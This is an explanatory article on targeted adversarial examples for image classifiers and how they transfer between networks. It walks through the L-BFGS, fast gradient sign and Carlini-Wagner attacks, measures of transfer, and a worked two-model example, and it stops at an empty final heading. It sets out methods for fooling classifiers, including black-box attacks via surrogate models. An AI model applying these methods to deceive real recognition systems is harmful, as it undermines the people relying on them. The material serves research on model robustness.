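# Targeted adversarial examples and their transfer between neural networks

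## What a targeted adversarial example is

A targeted adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer chosen in advance. The best-known early cases are in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper "ostrich".

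An untargeted adversarial example is easier to make, because any wrong label will do. An example of either kind is said to transfer if it also fools a second model that wasn't used to make it. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer between large image-recognition networks. Untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted examples made with the attack methods of the day almost never led the second network to give the chosen label.

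### Scores, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a long row of pixel values. Most experiments on transfer use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for which the list has 1,000 labels.

A neural network doesn't produce the label directly. It first computes a raw score for every label, the logit, and a function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

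p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m))

Here z_i is the logit of label i and m is the number of labels. Logits of 1, 0.5 and −1 become probabilities of about 57%, 35% and 8%. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so the label with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The classifier outputs that label.

The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a given label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. In the example just given, it is about 0.55 for the first label and 2.55 for the third. A targeted attack depends on being able to compute the loss for any label, true or false.

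Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on true labels, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which contains one number for each pixel value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient just as it computes the gradients used in training.

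The change must also stay small, because anyone can get the answer "ostrich" by pasting an ostrich into the image. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three norms in wide use. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. On the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, an L-infinity budget of 8 lets every value change by up to 8. An L2 budget lets a few values change a lot if the rest barely change. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

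Liu and colleagues report the root mean square deviation (RMSD), which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. It measures the typical change per value. Distances from different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers use different pixel scales. Carlini and Wagner use pixel values from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.01 on their scale equals a change of 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 255.

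Whether an attacker can compute a model's gradients depends on their access to it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attack as one with minimal or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to send queries and read the answers. Access to parameters and gradients is the part that matters for transfer. An attacker without it can make the perturbation on a surrogate model, a different model whose gradients are available, and then try the finished image on the victim model, hoping it works there too.

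*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a surrogate as a model built to approximate the victim. Often, though, the surrogate is an existing network that was not built for this purpose. Liu and colleagues, for example, downloaded published networks and attacked one with images made on another. Many papers, including this survey, call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target label, the wrong answer that the attacker wants.

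### Leaving one region and entering another

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. The surface where the answer changes from one label to another is a decision boundary. Suppose that the original image x lies in the region of its true label y, and write r for the perturbation. The two problems are then:

- **Untargeted:** find r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + r) ≠ y.
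- **Targeted:** find r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + r) = t, where t is a label other than y, chosen in advance.

An untargeted attack has to move the input out of the region of label y, which only requires some other label's logit to exceed y's. A targeted attack has to move the input into the region of the target label t, which requires t's logit to exceed every other logit. With 1,000 labels, each attack involves 999 inequalities, but the untargeted attack needs only one of them to hold, while the targeted attack needs all of them.

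Attacks usually replace these conditions with something that a gradient can act on. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, puts the pair compactly: within the budget, an untargeted attack maximises the loss for the true label y, and a targeted attack minimises the loss for the target label t. The simplest versions, which Liu and colleagues set out side by side, take a single step:

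- **Untargeted:** x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss for y)
- **Targeted:** x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for t)

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel value should move, so every value with a nonzero gradient shifts by exactly ε. The attacker then clips any values outside the permitted range. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, because a gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current image.

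One can also turn the problem round and, with no budget fixed, ask for the smallest perturbation that does the job. This is how Szegedy and colleagues stated it: minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = t, with all pixel values in range. Let d(t) be the size of that smallest perturbation for target label t. An image that leaves the region of y has to land in the region of some other label, so the set of untargeted successes is just all the targeted successes put together, for every possible t. The smallest member of a combined set is the smallest of the separate minima:

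smallest untargeted perturbation = minimum of d(t) over all t ≠ y

A targeted perturbation can therefore never be smaller than the best untargeted one. The two are equal if the attacker targets the nearest wrong label, and they always coincide when there are only two labels, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples*. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack for every label and keeping the closest result.

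The inequality holds for true minima, but Szegedy and colleagues note that finding the true minimum for a neural network is hard in general, so real attacks approximate it. A thorough targeted search can therefore find a smaller perturbation than a less thorough untargeted one. The inequality also concerns a single model and does not cover what happens when the image is given to another.

### Measuring transfer

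Untargeted transfer occurs when the victim model gives the altered image any wrong label. Liu and colleagues measure it by the victim's accuracy on the altered images, with lower accuracy meaning better transfer. Targeted transfer occurs when the victim gives the target label, and the matching rate is the share of altered images on which this happens. Every match is also a misclassification, so the matching rate can't exceed the share of altered images that the victim gets wrong.

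The matching rate depends on which images are counted. Suppose an attack reaches the target label on the surrogate for 50 of 100 images, and the victim also gives the target label for 10 of those 50 and for none of the rest. The matching rate is 10% if one counts all the images and 20% if one counts only those on which the attack worked on the surrogate. The fooling rate that Gu and colleagues describe uses only the successful attacks. So does Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, who defines both kinds of transfer as conditional probabilities. An image counts only if both models labelled the original correctly and the attack succeeded on the surrogate. Otherwise the figure mixes transfer with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack. Liu and colleagues dealt with accuracy by testing only images that all their networks labelled correctly. An attacker will care about the 10%, since failed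 attempts take effort too, but the 20% is a better measure of whether two models share a weakness.

Chance sets a baseline for the matching rate. A fooled victim that picked at random among 999 wrong labels would hit the target label about 0.1% of the time. A matching rate of 2% would therefore be twenty times chance, even though an attacker would see it as failure. On a data set with ten labels, the baseline is one in nine, or 11%, which makes it harder to tell whether matches are more than luck.

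Models don't err at random. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial examples tend to cause the "same mistake", where the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, although different mistakes occurred even between similar models. If the target label resembles the true one, such as another breed of dog, the victim may also sometimes give the target label through ordinary confusion. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by manually choosing target labels far in meaning from the true ones.

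### An example with two models and three labels

A small case shows how an error can transfer while the chosen label does not. Two models choose between the labels A, B and C. The input has two values, x1 and x2, which record how far an attacker has moved from the original, so the original is the point (0, 0). The logits are:

- **Model 1:** A = 1, B = 0.5 + x1, C = −1 + x2
- **Model 2:** A = 1, B = 0.4 + 0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2, C = −1 + 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2

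Both models answer A at the origin, and A is the true label. Model 1 is the surrogate and Model 2 the victim.

On Model 1, B trails A by 0.5 and gains one point for every unit of x1, so the boundary with B is 0.5 away. C trails by 2 and gains one point for every unit of x2, so reaching C costs 2. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the lesser of the two, 0.5, and an attacker who insists on C pays four times as much. (At exactly these distances the two scores tie; a successful attack goes slightly further.)

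| Step (x1, x2) | Model 1: A, B, C | Answer | Model 2: A, B, C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0.5, −1 | A | 1, 0.4, −1 | A |
| (0.8, 0) | 1, 1.3, −1 | B | 1, 1.04, −0.52 | B |
| (0, 2.1) | 1, 0.5, 1.1 | C | 1, 1.66, 0.68 | B |
| (−2.6, 4.5) | 1, −2.1, 3.5 | C | 1, 1.02, 1.04 | C |

The step (0.8, 0) makes both models answer B. If B was the target label, this is targeted transfer. The step had to go some distance past Model 1's boundary to fool Model 2 as well. A step of (0.6, 0) would have fooled Model 1 but left Model 2 at A, because along x1 alone Model 2 changes its answer only at 0.75.

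The step (0, 2.1) makes Model 1 output C, as the attacker wanted, but makes Model 2 output B, so the error transfers without the target label. If the two steps are treated as a test set, with B and C as their respective target labels, Model 2 has an accuracy of 0% and a matching rate of 50%.

The two models agree about C as closely as they do about B. The score of B rises fastest in the direction (1, 0) on Model 1 and (0.8, 0.6) on Model 2; for C the directions are (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between the two models' directions is 0.8 for both labels. C is harder to reach on Model 2 because moving along x2 raises C by 0.8 per unit but also raises B by 0.6, and B starts 1.4 points ahead. C therefore gains on B by only 0.2 per unit, so an attacker moving in this direction needs more than 7 units before Model 2 classifies the input as C, compared with 2 on Model 1.

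The last row of the table gives an input that both models label C. It decreases x1 to keep B's score low and uses x2 to raise C's, and its length is about 5.2. The nearest point that Model 2 labels C is about 5.1 from the origin, so a budget of 3 would rule out targeted transfer to C, even though it is ample for the surrogate. This example has only three labels and straight boundaries, so it can't show how often any of this happens in real networks, where an input may receive one of 998 other labels instead of the chosen one.

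The specific wrong label matters to both attackers and researchers. A person dodging a face-recognition camera can settle for any wrong name, but a person posing as an authorised user needs that user's name. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that researchers used for both purposes. For researchers, two models may fail on the same image for unrelated reasons, but if both give the same chosen label out of 1,000, coincidence is a poor explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) may offer a better one, which is that separately trained models learn similar non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

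## Szegedy and colleagues, 2014: the first attacks on deep networks

Attacks on classifiers are older than attacks on deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files from small neural networks and from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The disguise worked almost as often when they computed it on a surrogate trained on only 100 samples as when they computed it on the target classifier itself. Their classifiers had only two labels, malicious and legitimate, so an attacker could not choose between different wrong labels.

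Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013 and presented it at a conference in 2014. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to visualise what deep networks had learned rather than studying security. To do this, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, and were surprised that they could hardly see any difference.

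### The L-BFGS attack

The attack looks for the smallest perturbation r, in the L2 norm, for which f(x + r) = l, where l is the target label. That condition gives a gradient method nothing to work with, because the output either is l or isn't. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel value of x + r in [0, 1]

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second grows as the network gives less probability to l. The constant c sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If c is very high, the sum is smallest when the image is left unchanged. If c is very low, minimizing the sum can produce a large change for a little more probability. At some value in between, the network's answer only just becomes l, and the perturbation at that value is about the smallest this method can find.

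The paper describes a search for the minimum c that works. This is confusing because c multiplies the size of the perturbation in the formula, so the largest c that still works gives the smallest perturbation. "Minimum" would be right if the constant multiplied the loss, as it does in the version of the attack that Tabacof and Valle built for *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). They start the constant at a tiny value, double it until the attack succeeds, and then repeatedly halve the interval between a value that fails and one that succeeds.

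Every value of c requires a new optimisation. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The box-constrained version also keeps each pixel value within its range. Tabacof and Valle point out that such a method is practical here because the unknowns are pixel values. A handwritten digit has 784 of them and an input to the ImageNet network they attacked has 146,523, while training a network can involve hundreds of millions of weights.

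The result is only approximate. According to Szegedy and colleagues, the penalty method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex in the input, meaning bowl-shaped, with no local minimum other than the global one. (Strictly, this holds only with two labels. In the earlier three-label example, lowering the loss for B also pushes down C's score, which makes the perturbation larger and isn't necessary for B to win.) But the loss of a deep network has many valleys, and L-BFGS stops at the bottom of whichever one it enters. A smaller perturbation may exist in another valley, so the attack gives only an upper bound on the true minimum.

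Fixing the target label makes the search easier in one respect, because the region of each label in a linear classifier is convex. Tabacof and Valle note that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear model, because the combined region of all the wrong labels is not convex.

### Ostriches and digits

The attack needed only small changes to fool AlexNet, with an average distortion over 64 examples of 0.006508 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. Szegedy and colleagues say they chose the printed photographs, which the network then classified as ostriches, strictly at random, with no selection afterwards. One showed a school bus, which *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses to illustrate the effect. Tabacof and Valle ran their version of the attack on OverFeat, another ImageNet network, with five target labels and 25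 photographs. The changes had a similar spread, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images without labels. They had added a classifier that decided only whether an image showed a car, and small changes to the images made it miss cars it had recognised. They report that they found a close adversarial example for every sample on every network they studied.

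Szegedy and colleagues made most of their measurements on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits with ten labels. They attacked six models: three linear classifiers, two networks with two hidden layers each, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0% was 0.058 and 0.065 for the networks with two hidden layers and 0.086 for the autoencoder model. It ranged from 0.062 to 0.14 for the linear classifiers, so the weakness wasn't peculiar to deep networks. The linear classifier that needed 0.14 was also the least accurate, with 20% errors on ordinary test images.

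These figures are roughly 9 to 22 times the AlexNet figure, but much of the MNIST models' apparent sturdiness comes from the number of pixels. RMSD averages over all pixel values, about 150,000 for AlexNet and 784 for an MNIST digit, so an attacker with more pixels can spread a similar total change more thinly. Measured by L2 distance, the perturbations are about 2.5 for AlexNet and 1.6 to 1.8 for the two-layer MNIST networks.

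Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole pixel range, made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy on the same digits to 0%.

### Transfer between the MNIST models

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the images made on each of the six models on the other five. Images made on the linear classifier that needed the largest distortion, 0.14, caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% in the two-layer networks, while Gaussian noise of 0.3 caused only 5% and 4.3%. Images made on the larger two-layer network caused 20.3% errors in the smaller one, and images made on the smaller one caused 6.6% in the larger. Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network.

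Other entries are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. One linear classifier misclassified 22.7% of the adversarial images made for another, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images. The amount of distortion also differs from row to row, since each surrogate needed a different amount. A victim may therefore fail more often on one surrogate's images only because those images were changed more.

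All six models had learned from the same training images, so perhaps they shared a weakness because they shared its source. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common and trained three networks:

- **Network A:** hidden layers of 100 and 100 units, trained on the first half.
- **Network B:** hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, trained on the first half.
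- **Network C:** the same shape as A, trained on the second half.

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples from test images that none of the three networks had trained on. All three had error rates of about 2% on the unaltered test images.

| Change to the images | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made on A, 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made on B, 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
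| Made on C, 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made on A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made on B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made on C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The paper reports that "a relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples also fool networks trained on a disjoint training set. At minimal distortion, this is hard to reconcile with the table. The four error rates between networks trained on different halves of the data range from 5.1% to 8.2%, but noise of about the same size already causes error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%. The perturbations therefore add roughly three to six errors per hundred images. The test may also have used only 256 images, since all six error rates between different networks match whole numbers out of 256 after rounding. If so, the 5.9%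 rate represents 15 images, compared with about six expected from noise.

The 26.2% is also an exception. Images made on B fooled A, which has the same training images, about as often as they fooled C. Images made on C fooled A, which has the same shape, no more often than they fooled B. Only the 26.2% suggests that the training images matter more than the shape of the network.

The amplified images are much stronger evidence of transfer. Szegedy and colleagues kept the direction of each perturbation and increased its size from 0.06 to 0.1. (They call this a 40% increase, but it is about two-thirds.) Error rates between networks trained on different halves of the data rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%. Networks with no training images in common were therefore sensitive to some of the same directions. Transfer was much stronger between A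 and B, which were trained on the same half, with error rates of 98% and 96%.

Minimal perturbations are a poor test of this, because an image that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may fall short of the victim's, as in the earlier example with two models. Biggio and Roli, writing about security, also call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, because a real attacker would use whatever change is allowed to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. They consider minimal perturbations suited to studying how sensitive a model is, which is what Szegedy and colleagues were doing. Szegedy and colleagues concede that their examples become considerably less effective on a network trained on the other half of the data.

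*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also supports the claim about disjoint training sets, using models trained on five separate MNIST subsets of 10,000 images each. Among logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers, more than 94% of the adversarial examples that fooled one model also fooled another. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates why this might happen, with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of 3s and 7s. But separate subsets of MNIST still contain the same kind of image, so none of this shows what happens when two models learn from different sources.

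Szegedy and colleagues formulated the attack with a target label, but their transfer tables count every wrong answer as an error, so they don't show how often a second network gave that label. From the tables, we can tell only that at minimal distortion, C could have given A's target label for at most 5.9% of the images. The tables also cover only MNIST, so they don't show whether a second ImageNet network would also have classified the images as ostriches. Liu and colleagues were the first to test targeted transfer on ImageNet networks.

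### How far a small change can grow

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how a change too small to see could alter the output so much. A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, and each may enlarge the difference between two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of layer k is the smallest number L_k for which

‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖ ≤ L_k · ‖r‖

holds for every x and r, where φ_k is the function that the layer computes. A layer with a constant of 10 can make a difference at most ten times as large. For the whole network, the constants multiply, so the output can move by at most L_1 · L_2 · … · L_K times the size of the perturbation.

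The constants are hard to compute, but upper bounds are easier. Most layers in AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add a bias and set negative values to zero. The last two steps never enlarge the difference between two inputs, so the layer's bound is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter all over the image. A Fourier transform breaks this calculation into a separate matrix for each frequency, and the bound is the largest singular value among those matrices. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, can't enlarge a difference.

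The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. Their product, which excludes the contrast-normalisation layers, is about 790,000.

A bound of this kind can prove that small enough perturbations won't change a network's answer. Suppose the highest logit leads the next by 10. A change of length d in the output can shrink that lead by at most √2·d, or about 1.41·d, so no perturbation shorter than 10 / (1.41 × 790,000), or roughly 0.00001, can change the answer. The ostrich perturbations were about 2.5 long, so this guarantee is far too weak to be useful.

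The 790,000 is only an upper bound on AlexNet's instability. The product assumes that a single perturbation gets the maximum stretch in every layer, and such a perturbation may not exist. Szegedy and colleagues note that small bounds would guarantee that there are no adversarial examples, but large bounds don't show that there are any. They suggest penalising large bounds during training. They also acknowledge that the analysis doesn't explain transfer, because two networks could each be unstable in unrelated directions.

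### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues found it harder to explain how a network could do so well on new images and yet fail on others that look the same. They conjectured that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image would almost never hit. To explain why an optimiser still finds one near practically every image, they compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. Every number has fractions as close to it as you like, but a number picked at random from a continuous range is almost certainly not a fraction.

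The noise tests fit the first half of this idea. If random changes of the same size almost never cause errors, the harmful directions must be a small share of all directions. The idea also gave Szegedy and colleagues a reason to search for adversarial examples and train on them. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone, a penalty on large weights.

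The comparison with rational numbers can't be exact, because fractions come arbitrarily close to every number, whereas a clearly classified image has some distance within which its label doesn't change. The conjecture also doesn't easily explain transfer. If adversarial examples occurred only at scattered points, a second network with slightly different boundaries should hardly ever fail at the same ones. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) soon rejected the idea of fine pockets and argued that adversarial examples occupy broad regions, which result from the networks' largely linear behaviour. Szegedy was an author of both papers, and he and his colleagues had already written in the first that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples appear.

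Tabacof and Valle tested the size of the pockets. They took 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image 100 times, and checked whether the label changed. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to leave the adversarial region completely, especially on ImageNet. The regions around the original images were even more stable. These results are compatible with the earlier noise tests, because a region can be wide and still be hard to reach by chance from outside. They also make transfer less surprising, since a region with some width can overlap with the corresponding region in another network.

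There may be an enormous number of such regions. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that could be added to more than 100 different images and make an ImageNet classifier give each image its own arbitrarily chosen label. There are C^n ways to assign C labels to n images, and if a suitable perturbation exists for each assignment, the space around an image must contain about C^n regions. The paper roughly estimates the number of regions as 10^N, where N is on the order of 100.

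## Carlini and Wagner, 2017: the cost of choosing the wrong label

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks, and this idea led to much faster attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner presented a slower, more thorough attack that shows how much more an attacker must change an input to get a particular wrong label than to get any wrong label.

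### How small changes add up

A linear classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the input values. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, a score rises most when the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. The total rise is ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the mean absolute weight.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If two labels start with equal scores, a difference of 5.9 makes one about 365 times as probable as the other. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, they would typically move the score by only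 0.015, which fits the small effect of noise in the MNIST tests.

The fast gradient sign method applies the same reasoning to a network. Close to an image x, the loss for the true label is approximately

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g_1·r_1 + … + g_n·r_n

where g is the gradient of the loss at x. Each r_i can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when r_i = ε·sign(g_i). Adding this r to the image is the one-step untargeted attack described earlier. The same reasoning, applied to the loss for the target label, gives the targeted form, in which the attacker subtracts the step. The method is exact for a linear classifier with two labels but only approximate for a deep network.

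With ε = 0.25 on MNIST's scale of 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate to 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise linear units. The change was much larger than the roughly 0.06 that Szegedy and colleagues had needed on MNIST, but it took only one gradient calculation.

The linear explanation also predicts transfer. If models trained for the same task learn similar weights, a perturbation aligned with one model's weights will be roughly aligned with another's. The perturbation only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient of the victim model's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that networks agree on the wrong label because they all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data.

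To test this, they made adversarial examples on the maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and to an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. When both models in a pair were wrong, the linear classifier gave the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Chance would give about 11%. The explanation doesn't easily account for the RBF figure, since an RBF network isn't linear, though Goodfellow and colleagues argue that its behaviour has a strong linear component. Some of the agreement may also come from digits that look alike. And because the attacks were untargeted, they moved the maxout network to whichever wrong label was easiest to reach, which may well be easy to reach for other models too. Agreement on such a label doesn't show that one chosen by the attacker would transfer. A direct comparison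 of gradients on ImageNet came only later, from Liu and colleagues.

### The least likely label

On ImageNet, the easiest wrong label to produce is often uninteresting. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, mention one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. To get more interesting mistakes, such as a dog mistaken for an aeroplane, they targeted the label the network considered least likely for the original image. They repeated the targeted gradient-sign step, changing each pixel value by 1 each time and clipping the result to stay within ε of the original. For ε = 16, they took 20 steps.

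In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the same three researchers measured transfer between four of Google's Inception networks, which classify ImageNet images. The least-likely-label attack caused errors on more than 99% of images in the network used to create them, compared with 63% to 69% for the fast gradient sign method. But only 9% to 15% of its successful images fooled another of the networks, compared with 47% to 59% for the fast method. These figures count any wrong label as a success, so at most 15% of the least-likely-label images that fooled the first network could have received their target label from another. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they are computed on, but didn't test this.

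### An objective built on logits

Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that produces a target label t. They compared seven objective functions and built their attack on the best of them:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Here Z_i(x′) is the logit of label i for the altered image. The inner expression is the amount by which the highest logit among the other labels exceeds the logit of t. The attack minimises ‖r‖² + c·f(x + r), where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm.

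When κ is 0, the second term pushes the image towards t only while another label has a higher score. Once t's score matches the highest of the others, f stays at zero and only the size of the change is left to minimise. Cross-entropy, which the L-BFGS attack used, keeps falling as t's probability rises, so it favours further changes even after t has the highest score. On MNIST, it gave perturbations about 25% to 29% larger than f did.

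A positive κ makes the attack continue until t leads every other label by κ. The earlier example with two models and three labels shows why this could help with transfer. With κ = 0, neither B nor C transfers to Model 2. An attacker moving along x1 must give B a lead of just over 0.25 on Model 1 before Model 2 also outputs B, and an attacker moving along x2 must give C a lead of just over 5 on Model 1 before Model 2 outputs C.

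When Carlini and Wagner used probabilities instead of logits in the same formula, the attack reached the hardest target label on only 18% of images, compared with 100% for logits. Between the original image and the adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, which is consistent with the linear explanation. Its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. For an objective computed from probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, when it makes the penalty on size negligible.

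Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by optimising a new variable w, with

x_i + r_i = ½·(tanh(w_i) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel value, so any standard optimiser works. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. The tanh substitution made the attack more convenient but did little to strengthen it, because plain clipping after each step gave nearly identical distances with the best objective.

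The attack still has to search for the constant c, as the L-BFGS attack does, but here c multiplies f, so the smallest c that works is usually the best. When comparing objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each. They also built versions for the other two norms. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold, which it then lowers.

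### Easiest, average and hardest labels

Carlini and Wagner measured how much they had to change each image for a network to give it the easiest target label, a random one and the hardest one. They used 1,000 images from each of three data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs with ten labels) and ImageNet, where they attacked Inception v3. Their own attacks reached the target label in every case. The table shows the average sizes of the changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

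| Data set and norm | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, pixels changed | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
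| ImageNet, pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

An untargeted attack is equivalent to targeting the easiest wrong label. Measured by L2 distance, a random target label requires a perturbation about 1.3 times as large as an untargeted attack does on MNIST, twice as large on CIFAR-10 and three times as large on ImageNet. The hardest label on ImageNet requires one seven times as large. If the attacker instead minimizes the number of pixels changed, the hardest ImageNet label requires changing more than a hundred times as many pixels as an untargeted attack.

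Some of these ratios need correcting. The CIFAR-10 network was right only 80% of the time, and an image it already gets wrong needs no change to reach its easiest label. If a fifth of the averaged values are therefore zero, the average change needed to reach the easiest label on the remaining images is about 0.21, not 0.17. On ImageNet, trying all 999 wrong labels would have taken too long, so Carlini and Wagner tried 100 random ones per image. The easiest label had only about a one in ten chance of being among them, so the real gap between the easiest and hardest labels is probably wider than the table shows. Comparing the data sets is also risky, because the easiest and hardest of 100 labels will usually lie further apart than the easiest and hardest of nine, even if the networks are otherwise alike.

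Even the harder labels required only small changes to the image. An L2 distance of 0.96 over Inception's 268,203 pixel values is an RMSD of about 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, less than a third of the RMSD for the ostrich examples on AlexNet. Carlini and Wagner claim they could change an ImageNet image's classification to any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their average of 0.004 for the easiest label is about one step out of 255, which supports the claim for that label. A random label took about one and a half steps and the hardest about two and a half, which would still be very hard to see.

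Using a weak attack can increase the change needed as much as choosing a difficult label. DeepFool, an older untargeted attack that treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary, needed an average change of 0.91 to reach any wrong label on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner needed 0.96 to reach a random one. On CIFAR-10, they needed 0.51 to reach even the hardest label, while DeepFool needed 0.85 to reach any wrong label.

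The fast gradient sign method does much worse when it has to produce a chosen label. It reached the easiest label on 99% to 100% of images in all three data sets. For a random label, its success rate was 42% on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and only 2% on ImageNet, even though Carlini and Wagner used the best step size for each image. The iterative version reached a random label on 99% of ImageNet images and the hardest label on 98%. A single-step attack that fails to produce the target label on the surrogate is unlikely to produce it on a victim, so its low matching rate is weak evidence about whether models share weaknesses.

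### Where the regions lie

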